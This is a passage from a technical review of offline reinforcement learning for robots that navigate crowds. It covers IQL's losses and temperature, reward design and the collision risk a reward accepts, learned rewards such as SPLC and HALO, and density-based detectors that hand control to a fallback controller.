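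$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\right|\,\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A recorded action therefore has weight $\tau$ if its Q-value is above $V$ and $1-\tau$ if it is below. The value that minimises this loss is the $\tau$-*expectile* of the recorded actions' Q-values, and fitting it is called *expectile regression*. With $\tau = 0.5$, all recorded actions have equal weight and the expectile is the mean.

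Suppose that half the recorded actions in a state have a Q-value of −0.25, because they end in an immediate collision, and the other half have a Q-value of 1. The mean is 0.375. For $\tau = 0.8$, the expectile $m$ is where the weighted pulls from above and below balance:

$$0.8\,(1 - m) = 0.2\,(m + 0.25) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 0.75$$

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action and never exceeds it, so IQL can approximate the maximum in the Bellman equation without evaluating unrecorded actions. With a moderate $\tau$, however, a rare good action has little effect on $V$. If only 5% of the actions in the example are worth 1, the 0.8-expectile is −0.03, and $\tau$ has to rise to 0.99 for the expectile to reach 0.80. The researchers note that training becomes harder as $\tau$ rises, so they treat it as a setting to tune.

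The second loss trains $Q$ with the value of the next recorded state:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

A single network could do both jobs, but it would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by chance. If going through the gap in the hall ends in a collision half the time, the two outcomes are worth about 0.66 and −0.225, and the action is worth their average, about 0.22. The 0.8-expectile of the outcomes is 0.48, which would make this dangerous move look as good as waiting. IQL avoids this by averaging over outcomes in $L_Q$ and giving higher values more weight only when it compares actions in $L_V$.

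That separation works fully only if the data contain the same action in the same state many times. Arrangements of pedestrians rarely repeat, so $Q$ has to average over similar encounters. A network that memorises individual crossings instead would give a lucky pass a high value, and the expectile would then favour it.

IQL never estimates the value of unseen actions during training and does not penalize them. Its value estimates use an upper expectile, which is higher than the average value of the recorded actions. Some later papers, including *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), call these estimates conservative, which is misleading if it suggests that they are pessimistic.

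### What the temperature does

The third loss turns the values into a policy by *advantage-weighted regression*, which is behaviour cloning with a different weight on each recorded action:

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The difference $Q - V$ is the *advantage*, and $\beta$ is the temperature parameter (strictly, an inverse temperature). The table shows the weights for the two actions in the example, where $V$ is 0.75. The last column gives the ratio of the weights of two actions whose values differ by 0.09.

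| $\beta$ | Weight of the action worth 1 | Weight of the action worth −0.25 | Ratio for a difference of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.00005 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | practically 0 | 8,100 |

With an inverse temperature of zero, IQL is plain cloning, and at 100 it copies almost only the action it rates highest. Kostrikov and colleagues used values of 3 for simulated running and 10 for mazes, and they capped each transition's weight at 100 so that a few transitions could not dominate training.

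The temperature also affects whether the finished policy takes actions that are absent from the recordings, even though IQL never evaluates such actions in training. Kostrikov and colleagues' policy outputs a normal distribution centred on one velocity. If half the recordings pass a pedestrian on the left at a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second and half pass on the right at the same speed, plain cloning centres the policy on the average, which is straight at the pedestrian. If passing on the left has a value of 0.65 and passing on the right has a value of 0.60, the IQL policy moves the robot left at only 0.04 metres per second with $\beta = 3$, but at 0.49 metres per second with $\beta = 100$.

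A high temperature makes the policy sensitive to errors in the estimated return. When $\beta$ is 100, an overestimate of 0.05 multiplies an action's weight by about 150. In the example, that would only make the robot pass on the slightly worse side, but when the options are close in value, it could also make the robot choose the gap.

On standard benchmarks, IQL matched CQL on running and hopping tasks and scored higher in mazes that require the robot to join pieces of different recordings, with 378 points out of 600 against 304. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists an alternative to the third loss, a TD3+BC-style update that uses IQL's values. This update relies on Q-values for the policy's own actions, so it loses part of IQL's protection.

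### IQL in a simulated crowd

Zhou and colleagues applied IQL to their ORCA recordings in 2023, with $\tau = 0.8$ and $\beta = 100$. Their main addition was a *spatial-temporal transformer*, which processes the list of pedestrians before the three IQL networks use it. The transformer receives the last three states, which span half a second. Its first stage compares the people present at each moment and computes how much attention to give each one. For person $i$, the weight on person $j$ is

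$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network learns to compute from each person's data. The second stage does the same across the three moments for each person, which lets it pick up turns and changes of speed. The network then averages the results and adds the robot's own state. $Q$, $V$ and the policy each have their own copy.

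Every method was tested on 500 crossings in the simple setting (six pedestrians) and 500 in the complex one (nine). The pedestrians ignored the robot, as in the recordings. Among the online methods, the 2018 method by Chen and colleagues performed best.

| Method | Simple: collided | Time | Reward | Complex: collided | Time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 6.6% | 14.0 s | 0.785 | 7.2% | 16.2 s | 0.656 |
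| Behaviour cloning | 14.4% | 14.0 s | 0.707 | 19.8% | 18.2 s | 0.464 |
| Plain IQL | 10.6% | 12.2 s | 0.786 | 14.0% | 13.4 s | 0.657 |
| IQL with transformer | 1.6% | 12.5 s | 0.960 | 2.4% | 13.5 s | 0.873 |
| Chen and colleagues (online) | 0.6% | 11.4 s | 1.025 | 1.6% | 11.8 s | 0.971 |

The full method collided at least two thirds less often than ORCA and was also faster, although it was trained only on recordings of ORCA's driving. This is the clearest sign so far that offline learning can improve on its logging policy in a crowd. The full method also collided less often than the three other online methods, which had collisions in about 4% of simple crossings and between 3.4% and 12.2% of complex ones.

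Chen and colleagues' method was faster in both settings, but its advantage in avoiding collisions is less certain. Across both settings combined, it collided 11 times in 1,000 crossings and the full method 20 times, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in seven. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of exploration in offline learning.

They also claim about 30% better "sampling efficiency" than Chen and colleagues' method. They define this as average reward divided by the number of training transitions, which is a poor measure of driving. In the simple setting, behaviour cloning scores 0.141 and Chen and colleagues' method 0.147, although cloning collided 24 times as often.

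To check that the policy would run on a robot, Zhou and colleagues put it on a TurtleBot3 in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, again with ORCA pedestrians. They published a video but no numerical results, and did not test a physical robot.

### Why two of the policies collided more than ORCA

The behaviour-cloned policy collided more than twice as often as ORCA, the controller it copied. One likely cause is that ORCA often picks a velocity on the edge of what its rule permits, which leaves little room for error. A copy that errs towards a pedestrian by 0.1 metres per second uses up the 20-centimetre safety margin in two seconds. Averaging between passing left and passing right would cause further collisions, as would the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake.

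Zhou and colleagues describe both ORCA and its clone as conservative because they take long detours around people. The clone's collision rate shows that such detours don't guarantee safety.

Plain IQL, by contrast, did about as well as ORCA on the reward it was trained to maximize. Its average reward was 0.786 against ORCA's 0.785 in the simple setting, and 0.657 against 0.656 in the complex one. It drove faster but hit more people, and the two effects cancelled out under this reward.

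IQL also had few different actions to choose from, because the data came from a single policy, ORCA with a little noise. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline methods of the time failed to outperform the policy that produced the data when there was only one. On Chen, Fu and colleagues' recordings, which contain far more collisions, plain IQL reduced the collision rate to 6.2%. It seems easier to improve on bad driving than on fairly good driving, though the two studies differ in other ways.

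Poor settings may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues trained plain IQL with the settings of their full method and do not mention tuning it separately. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed one detail of IQL at a time on standard benchmarks, and five of the changes each lowered the total score by 14% to 17%. These included changing the policy's learning rate, setting $\tau$ too high and leaving out reward normalisation. A better-tuned plain IQL might therefore have come closer to the full method.

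### How much the representation contributed

Replacing cloning with plain IQL reduced the collision rate by 3.8 percentage points in the simple setting and 5.8 in the complex one. Adding the transformer reduced it by another 9.0 and 11.6 points. About two thirds of the total improvement came with the transformer's representation, and about one third with the use of rewards.

Zhou and colleagues plausibly attribute plain IQL's difficulties to a description of the crowd that generalises poorly. If the plain network receives the pedestrians as one long list, it has to learn that their order doesn't matter, and six people can be listed in 720 orders. Averaging over people removes this problem. The transformer also receives people's movements over the last half second, which give some hint of where they are going.

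Zhou and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. They also left out the most informative comparison, behaviour cloning with the same transformer. If that policy had collided in 3% of crossings, nearly all the improvement would have come from the representation rather than IQL's values, whereas a rate of 12% would mean that the two depend on each other. They do not report repeated training runs either, so the split of two thirds to one third is only a rough guide.

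### What the logging policy never did

IQL can handle rare actions better than CQL. In the earlier example where waiting was better by 0.09, CQL with a penalty weight of 0.1 ranked waiting higher only if the operator had waited in nearly a third of the recorded encounters. With $\beta = 100$, IQL multiplies the weight of waiting by 8,100 relative to going through. Even if the operator waited in 5% of encounters, waiting makes up 99.8% of the total weight in the data the policy imitates. With $\beta = 10$ it makes up only 11%, so the robot would mostly keep driving. This assumes that IQL has learned the values of both actions correctly, which is harder for the action with few examples.

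If the operator never waited, no temperature setting will teach the policy to wait, because there are no examples of waiting to weight. The other methods in this family are limited by the same gap in the data. BCQ's generative model will almost never propose a stop, and TD3+BC penalises the policy for the difference between stopping and the recorded speed. A latent policy can stop only by using codes to which the flow model assigns very low probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from IQL that a policy can improve without maximising over unsupported actions. A robot near people can then improve only by selecting and recombining actions that somebody has already taken.

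Recombining can still produce useful caution. If the recordings contain stops in front of doors but none in front of pedestrians, a network might also stop for pedestrians, since it has to generalise between states. None of the three losses ensures this, and a test on crossings like the recorded ones would not show whether it had happened. A developer who wants a robot to stop for people therefore needs recordings in which it does.

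### Adjusting IQL for distribution shift

Later work adds a penalty to IQL or changes its policy. The two examples here come from outside crowd navigation.

He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *DiSA-IQL*, worked with a simulated soft snake robot that has to reach a target. They lower IQL's values and advantages by a penalty that depends on $n$, the number of times the data contain that action in that state:

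$$P = \alpha\,\frac{\log n}{n}$$

The weight $\alpha$ shrinks to zero during training. He and colleagues also cap the fraction at the logarithm of the number of states, which it never reaches. When the targets were in the same region as the training data, their method reached 100% of them, plain IQL 93.3% and CQL 65.8%. Behaviour cloning reached 99.2%, so here too plain IQL did no better than copying one good policy. They report that their method also did best when the targets were in a region missing from the training data.

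The formula is meant to penalise rare actions most, but an action that appears once incurs no penalty, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The penalty is largest for an action that appears three times. In a crowd, almost every combination of state and action appears once, so the penalty would vanish unless the developer first grouped similar states. With sensible grouping, it would fall on rare actions such as emergency stops, as CQL's penalty does.

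*From Suboptimal to Optimal* leaves IQL's value learning nearly unchanged, typically with $\tau = 0.7$, but uses the advantages to guide a latent flow policy that produces an action in a single step. Matsumoto and Kurazume tried the same kind of policy, which can represent passing on the left and passing on the right without averaging them. It is uncertain whether combining it with IQL's values would reduce collisions, since their flow model collided slightly more often than plain cloning when it only copied ORCA.

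## What the reward and the recorded failures teach the robot

CQL, IQL and the other offline methods all maximise the reward the developer supplies. If that reward makes a risky shortcut worthwhile, the robot will take it even if the method has learned perfect values.

### The price of two seconds

The examples so far have used the reward that Chen and colleagues adopted from earlier work in 2018, which is the usual one in crowd navigation, but without its penalty for passing close. If $d_t$ is the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during a step, the reward for that step is

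$$R_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d_t < 0 \text{ (a collision)} \\ -0.1 + d_t/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d_t < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the robot is at its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still lists the same reward values. In its tests, any approach within 50 centimetres counts as discomfort, but this reward includes no penalty for closeness until the gap falls below 20 centimetres.

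Suppose a robot can cross a hall in 12 seconds by a safe route or in 10 by a shortcut. On the shortcut, it hits somebody after five seconds with probability $p$. With a discount of 0.9 per second, the two routes are worth the same when

$$(1-p)\times 0.9^{10} - p \times 0.25 \times 0.9^{5} = 0.9^{12}$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.13$. Under this reward, the best policy accepts a collision risk of up to 13% to save two seconds.

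The size of the collision penalty makes little difference to the limit. Without any penalty, the limit would be 19%, because a collision also ends the crossing and the robot loses the reward for arriving. The table shows the limit for other penalties.

| Collision penalty, if the goal is worth 1 | Accepted risk for two seconds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 11 | 1% |
| 112 | 0.1% |

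Some recent rewards penalize collisions more heavily. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives +10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision, the same ratio as in the third row. It also rewards progress and penalizes time, which would change the exact figure.

The penalty for passing close can matter more than the penalty for colliding. At four steps a second, spending half a second 10 centimetres from somebody lowers the discounted return by about 0.06. That nearly cancels the shortcut's gain, so the highest collision risk the robot will accept drops to about 2%. If the robot instead passes at 30 centimetres and the danger is that somebody suddenly turns, a successful pass incurs no penalty and the limit stays at 13%.

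A robot may collide less often than the accepted risk allows. When Chen and colleagues tested with an invisible robot, they removed the penalty for passing close, and their policy still reached its goal in every crossing, presumably because it had found routes that were both fast and safe. The limit matters when a crowd forces the robot to choose between speed and safety.

Value pessimism can't correct the accepted risk, because the value estimates are accurate. A pessimistic method might avoid the shortcut when data is scarce, but with more recordings it would no longer do so.

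Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that arrives, a car that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate scored crashing above staying parked. By their rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

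The crowd-navigation reward passes the first of these checks, since a collision scores −0.25 and standing still scores 0, but it does badly on the second. Without discounting, as in Knox and colleagues' calculation, driving scores higher on average than standing still until four in five crossings end in a collision. If crossings are eight metres long and collisions happen halfway, that is one collision every six metres driven.

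Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that heavy penalties during training may teach a robot never to move. They suggest starting from a good policy or raising the penalty gradually. The objection seems weaker for offline learning, because the recordings already contain plenty of successful crossings.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A *constrained* method takes safety out of the trade-off. It gives the robot a separate cost for unsafe behaviour and maximises the reward while keeping the average cost near a limit. Yao and colleagues, who limited how far their robot intruded on the space around people, argue that an ordinary reward supplies only a total, so nothing keeps its safety component within a chosen range. Their training scores each action by

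$$A = \frac{A^R - \lambda A^C}{1+\lambda}$$

where $A^R$ is the action's advantage in reward, $A^C$ is the extra cost it brings, and $\lambda$ is the price of that cost. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average cost per crossing is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

At any given moment $\lambda$ acts like a fixed penalty, but with a constraint the developer chooses how much unsafe behaviour to allow, and training finds the value of $\lambda$. A developer who sets a fixed penalty instead finds out only afterwards how much unsafe behaviour remains.

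It is hard to train a robot with a limit on collisions themselves. *SoNIC* (2024), earlier work by Yao and colleagues, points out that a collision counts toward the limit only at the end of an episode, which gives the algorithm little feedback. Both methods therefore limit intrusions into a buffer zone, which can happen at any step. A robot can stay within that limit and still collide, as Yao and colleagues' robot sometimes did.

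Developers can also set several limits. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) studies a robot that follows a person through a crowd. The paper uses separate costs for straying from that person, getting close to other people and getting close to obstacles. The robot then can't make up for brushing past a bystander by keeping up with the person, as it could if the costs were added together.

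An average can hide rare but severe risks. A robot limited to an average collision rate of 1% could still take a 50% chance of hitting somebody in one of every 50 crossings. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (October 2026) therefore adjusts the penalty for unsafe behaviour according to the worst episodes. It scores each episode on collisions, near-collisions and predicted near-collisions, then averages the scores over a chosen share of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In three changed crowds, the method's collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method in the comparison. The method also replaced the usual circles of uncertainty around people with ellipses, so the focus on the worst episodes may not account for all of the improvement.

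These constrained methods all train online, where the robot can measure its costs by driving. An offline method would have to estimate the costs of unrecorded actions, and those estimates would be subject to the same errors as Q-values.

### Learning the reward from automatic labels

In *SPLC*, from July 2026, Chen, Fu and colleagues replaced the handwritten reward with a learned one. A program draws 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from the recordings and labels the better segment in each pair. A neural network then learns a reward consistent with the labels.

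The program first checks for collisions. If only one segment contains a collision, the other gets a label of 0.9 and the colliding one gets 0.1. Otherwise, the segment that brought the robot closer to its goal gets 0.7 and the other 0.3. The program then adjusts these last two labels for time spent in a danger zone around pedestrians, by subtracting $\alpha$ from the first segment's label and adding it to the second's:

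$$\alpha = 0.1\tanh\left(\frac{\mu^0-\mu^1}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $\mu^0$ and $\mu^1$ are the shares of steps that the two segments spend in the danger zone, and the denominator is the range across the dataset. The fraction never exceeds 1, so $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.076. Proximity decides which segment gets the better label only when the two make exactly equal progress. If one segment keeps the robot in the danger zone throughout but makes a centimetre more progress than a segment that never enters it, the first still gets the better label, 0.62 against 0.38.

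The network is a *preference transformer*, which reads a whole segment and outputs a reward $\hat{r}_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ for each step. The reward for a step can therefore depend on what happened earlier in the segment. Training fits the two totals to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma^1} w_t \hat{r}_t}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma^1} w_t \hat{r}_t} + e^{\sum_{\sigma^0} w_t \hat{r}_t}}$$

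The left side is the predicted probability that segment $\sigma^1$ is better than $\sigma^0$. After training, the network assigns a reward to each recorded transition, and IQL, CQL or TD3+BC learns a policy from the labelled transitions.

The labelling rules put collisions strictly first, but the learned reward trades safety against speed at a rate that nobody chose directly. In this formula, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the two totals and a label of 0.7 to a difference of 0.85, so three wins on progress roughly outweigh one collision.

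Collisions probably also determine few of the labels. A collision ends the crossing, so only a segment that runs to the end can contain one. If steps last a quarter of a second and the program draws segments at random within crossings, one or two segments in a hundred would contain a collision, and collisions would determine the labels of 40 to 80 of the 2,000 pairs. A segment that stops just before a collision counts as safe, and probably as good progress too.

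Chen, Fu and colleagues compared their reward with three others, using the same recordings and 500 test crossings for each combination. One was a handwritten reward, designed later than the 1 and −0.25 reward, that also gives credit for progress. Another came from human labels, and the third came from a method that tolerates wrong labels.

| Reward | IQL: collided | CQL: collided | TD3+BC: collided | TD3+BC: ran out of time |
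|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 6.2% | 63.6% | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Human labels | 6.8% | 17.4% | 7.0% | 30.8% |
| Tolerant of wrong labels | 7.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Automatic labels (SPLC) | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% |

The effect of the reward depended on the offline method. CQL did badly with the handwritten reward, for reasons that remain unclear, and the automatic labels cut its collisions by more than 90%. With IQL, the automatic labels made no clear difference. The collision counts were 27 and 31, and chance would produce a gap that size more than half the time. With TD3+BC, the automatic and human labels led to similar collision rates, but the robot trained on human labels ran out of time in nearly a third of its crossings.

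The results support the claim that this reward works well with all three methods on this dataset, although Chen, Fu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The results don't establish their broader conclusion that their labels measure social norms more faithfully. The labels also leave part of the reward undetermined. If the weights in every segment add up to the same total, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. But it does change how much reward the robot loses when a collision ends a crossing early, and so how hard it tries to avoid collisions.

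### Whose norms the labels express

The automatic labels reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the rules, and no pedestrians took part in the labelling. Under those rules, a robot should first avoid collisions, then move toward its destination, and, as a minor consideration, stay out of danger zones.

In the hall with the two walkers, a robot gets a better label for squeezing between them without touching anyone than for pausing to let them pass, because pausing means a few seconds without progress. Many pedestrians would presumably prefer it to wait. The rules also treat all collisions alike, regardless of speed, and don't cover cutting between people in conversation or making the robot's intentions clear.

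Chen, Fu and colleagues blame the weaker results with human labels on the labellers' subjectivity. Rules are more consistent, but that doesn't mean they describe what people want more accurately. The main results cover arrivals, collisions, timeouts and crossing times, which don't measure whether pedestrians would find the robot more considerate. The only evidence for that is a set of example paths.

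Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should reflect the interests of nearby pedestrians as well as those of passengers, manufacturers and regulators, and note that these interests vary from place to place. One way to include pedestrians in the reward is to penalise a robot for changing how they would otherwise have walked, as SACSoN's objective does.

### HALO and judgements from people

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) learned a reward from human judgements of camera images. Annotators went through about 107,000 frames from 25 SCAND scenes and answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or driving poorly.

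SCAND contains very few mistakes, so Seneviratne and colleagues added 116 scenes from a legged robot. About 100 of these are short clips that stop just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour. When an annotator marked a frame as dangerous, the program replaced the recorded action with a corrective one, usually slower and with a sharp turn.

For each frame, the program ranks 25 combinations of speed and turning rate. The recorded or corrected action always comes first, and the answers determine how far the ranking favours alternatives on either side. A network learns to reproduce the rankings through the *Plackett–Luce* model, which extends paired comparisons to whole lists. If $\theta_{(j)}$ is the reward of the action in place $j$ of a list of $n$, the probability of that list is

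$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{(j)}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{\theta_{(k)}}}$$

The network takes as input the image and the path an action would trace across the floor. This input doesn't include the destination, so Seneviratne and colleagues added hand-designed terms for distance and heading to the goal before training policies.

This reward mostly reflects the norms of SCAND's operators, since their action ranks first unless someone flags it. The annotators used the robot's camera view to judge its possible actions, which is different from asking pedestrians how close they would like it to come.

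HALO ranks actions that nobody recorded, including stops. A planner that checks many candidate actions can make full use of these rankings, but IQL can't, because it learns only from recorded actions.

Seneviratne and colleagues tested both uses on a wheeled Clearpath Husky, running each method ten times in each of three places with pedestrians. The planner was the dynamic window approach (DWA), which simulates short paths and picks the one with the best score. The table shows how many times the robot reached its goal without a collision.

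| Method | Outdoors, at a crosswalk | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| HALO reward, TD3+BC | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| HALO reward, DWA planner | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Handwritten reward, IQL | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Handwritten reward, TD3+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DWA planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |

IQL succeeded in 25 of 30 runs with the learned reward, compared with 6 with the handwritten reward, a gap too big to be chance. But the conventional planner did just as well outdoors and failed only in the hallway, where its lidar could not detect the glass.

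These results are weaker evidence about safety around people, because a failure can mean hitting a person, hitting a wall or never arriving. The IQL and TD3+BC policies and the planner all used the same HALO reward, which is based on human judgements. On the low-light pavement, the planner kept a wide distance from pedestrians, while the two policies tended to pass closer.

Seneviratne and colleagues report that the robot still sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view. The robot also did not seem to account for its own width, and a change in lighting could make it fail in a scene it had handled before.

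### Learning from failures without copying them

HALO's clips stop short of a collision. Wang, Cheng and colleagues used recordings of complete failures in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (April 2026). They were concerned that a failed run shows where the danger is but not what the robot should have done, so a policy that copies it may learn to drive into things.

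In their version of IQL, the value networks learn from both successful and failed runs, while the policy copies actions only from successful ones. A collision lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it, so the policy gives less weight to similar actions in the successful runs.

A policy trained online produced the data by driving a simulated robot around a cluttered room. Of the 200,000 transitions, 10% came from runs that ended in a collision. To keep the robot from becoming too cautious, Wang, Cheng and colleagues set the share of these transitions at only 1.5% of each batch used to train the value networks, or about four out of 256.

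The tests used the training room and two others, with obstacles but no pedestrians described in any of them.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from all runs, policy from successes | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |
| IQL, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| IQL, all runs mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |

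The methods rank in the order the idea predicts, but the differences are small. With 50 tasks in each room and three trials, the full method had 49 collisions in 450 runs and behaviour cloning had 59. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in ten.

A low inverse temperature may partly explain the poor result for mixed data. Wang, Cheng and colleagues set it to 1, far below the 100 that Zhou and colleagues used in their crowd, so plain IQL may have copied many of the bad moves. The effect depends on the size of the rewards, which Wang, Cheng and colleagues do not report.

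The method completed its tasks without a collision on two real robots, a TurtleBot2 in three indoor settings and a four-legged Unitree Go2 in another. The other methods hit obstacles or got stuck. Wang, Cheng and colleagues show the paths but do not report the number of runs. The tests involved almost no people. In one run, a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of the Go2, which avoided them and carried on.

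Training on fewer failures could make a robot underestimate the risk of collision in a crowd. Among fixed obstacles, the same move from the same place nearly always has the same result, so training the value networks on fewer collisions does little to distort their estimates. Among people, the same move may succeed one day and fail the next. Suppose that going through the gap in the hall ends in a collision 30% of the time. Cutting failed runs from 10% to 1.5% of the training batches would lower the apparent collision rate to about 5%. The estimated value of going through would rise from 0.39 to about 0.61, well above the 0.48 for waiting, so the robot would go through. To use this method among pedestrians, a developer would have to include collisions in the value networks' training batches as often as they occurred in the recordings, or correct the estimates for the difference.

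## Detecting unfamiliar situations and handing over control

A policy trained offline outputs a velocity even in situations unlike any in its recordings. CQL and IQL affect how the policy is trained, but the trained policy still does not signal when a situation is unfamiliar. Developers can add, without retraining the policy, a *detector*, which scores how unfamiliar the situation is, and a *fallback controller*, which steers the robot while the score is above a threshold.

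### Judging the present step or where it leads

The simplest detector is a *density model*, a network that estimates how densely the recordings cover a given state and action. Its score is usually the negative logarithm of that density, $-\log P(s,a)$, which is higher for rarer combinations. Each extra point means the density is lower by a factor of about 2.7.

A familiar action can still lead somewhere unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore defined a score that includes the future:

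$$G(s,a) = \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a')\right\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. $G$ is the larger of the current step's score and the lowest $G$ available from $s'$, so it equals the worst score the robot must pass through even if it chooses the best continuation. The algorithm starts with $G = -\log P$ and applies the update repeatedly, much as Q-learning does with the Bellman equation.

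Suppose the threshold is 6 and the robot in the hall is about to enter the gap. The recordings contain many robots entering gaps like this one, so the step scores only 2. At the second step, the robot can go straight, which scores 3, or veer slightly, which scores 4. But either move puts it right in front of an oncoming walker. The recordings contain almost no examples of that situation, so even the most familiar action there scores 9. The density there is about 1,100 times lower than at the first step.

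If nothing later scores higher, $G$ is 9 at the third step. At the second step, the two moves score 3 and 4, both below 9, so $G$ is 9 for either move. At the first step, $G$ is the larger of 2 and 9, which is again 9. That exceeds the threshold, so the detector stops the robot from entering the gap. A detector that checks only the present step would allow the first two moves and raise the alarm at the third, when the robot is already between the walkers. Waiting scores 4, 5 and 3, so its $G$ is 5 and the detector allows it, although at the first step waiting is less familiar than going, with a score of 4 against 2.

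Checking the density along a longer plan doesn't fully solve the problem. Kang and colleagues constructed an example in which a planner keeps to actions well covered by the data for its whole planning horizon, then reaches a dead end one step later. This happens for any fixed horizon, even if the planner's models of the data and the environment are perfect.

They tested $G$ as a limit on a planner in three simulations: Hopper, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose had to be controlled. In all three, the planner earned more reward with this limit than with one based on present density or on disagreement between several models. On Hopper, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, while a strict one kept it in the familiar state of standing still, without moving forward. A strict threshold would make a robot in a crowd stand still only if its recordings contained plenty of standing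 still.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kang and colleagues proved that after any action with $G$ below the threshold, some sequence of actions keeps $G$ below it at every later step. The proof assumes that $G$ is correct and that the state and action fully determine the next state. To keep $G$ below the threshold, the robot also has to follow such a sequence.

Pedestrians break the second assumption, because the same move can lead to different arrangements of people. Training fits $G$ by squared error, so the learned value is close to the average over the recorded outcomes. If a move with a present score of 2 leads to a $G$ of 9 in four out of ten recordings and 3 in the rest, its learned $G$ is about 5.4, and a threshold of 6 would accept the move.

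$G$ must also be learned from the same limited data as the policy. Because the formula takes the minimum over actions, an estimate that is too low can make an unseen action look familiar. The maximum in the Bellman equation can similarly make an unseen action look valuable. Kang and colleagues counter this with a penalty from CQL, which here raises the estimates for unseen actions.

They also derived a weaker guarantee for an imperfect $G$, but it loosens quickly if training discounts the future. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a threshold of 6, the guarantee is only that some continuation keeps the score below about 17 after ten steps, which is two and a half seconds at four steps a second. This bound does not account for learning errors.

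Even a perfect guarantee would only keep the robot in situations that the training data covers well. If the operator regularly passed people with ten centimetres to spare, the detector gives passing that closely a low anomaly score and may raise the alarm when the robot stops. Like value pessimism, such a detector does not measure danger to pedestrians, so any cautious motion has to come from the fallback controller.

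### A detector in a simulated crowd

In 2023, Wu and colleagues added such a detector to their two CQL robots, which had learned from ORCA's driving among four pedestrians. A flow model learned the density of the recorded data from the *latent features*, the numbers that the policy's encoder computes from the positions and velocities. Another network then learned $G$ from these densities.

At each step, the robot computes $G$ for the velocity that the CQL policy proposes. If $G$ is below the threshold, the robot uses that velocity. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues' cautious social-force controller takes over. They first set the threshold half a standard deviation below the mean score of the training data. Each row of the table covers 500 crossings among four pedestrians.

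| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, attention encoder | 78% | 18% | 13.4 s |
| The same with detector | 92% | 5% | 14.98 s |
| CQL, graph encoder | 33% | 67% | 8.3 s |
| The same with detector, first threshold | 78% | 21% | 19.4 s |
| The same with detector, stricter threshold | 98% | 1% | 18.9 s |
| Social-force fallback alone | 100% | 0% | 18.4 s |

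With the attention encoder, the detector removed nearly three quarters of the collisions and made crossings 1.6 seconds longer. The fallback alone removed all of them but added a further 3.4 seconds. Under the usual crowd-navigation reward, with a discount of 0.9 per second, the combination scores about 0.18 and the fallback alone about 0.14. Choosing by reward would therefore favor the combination, even though it hits a pedestrian in one crossing out of 20.

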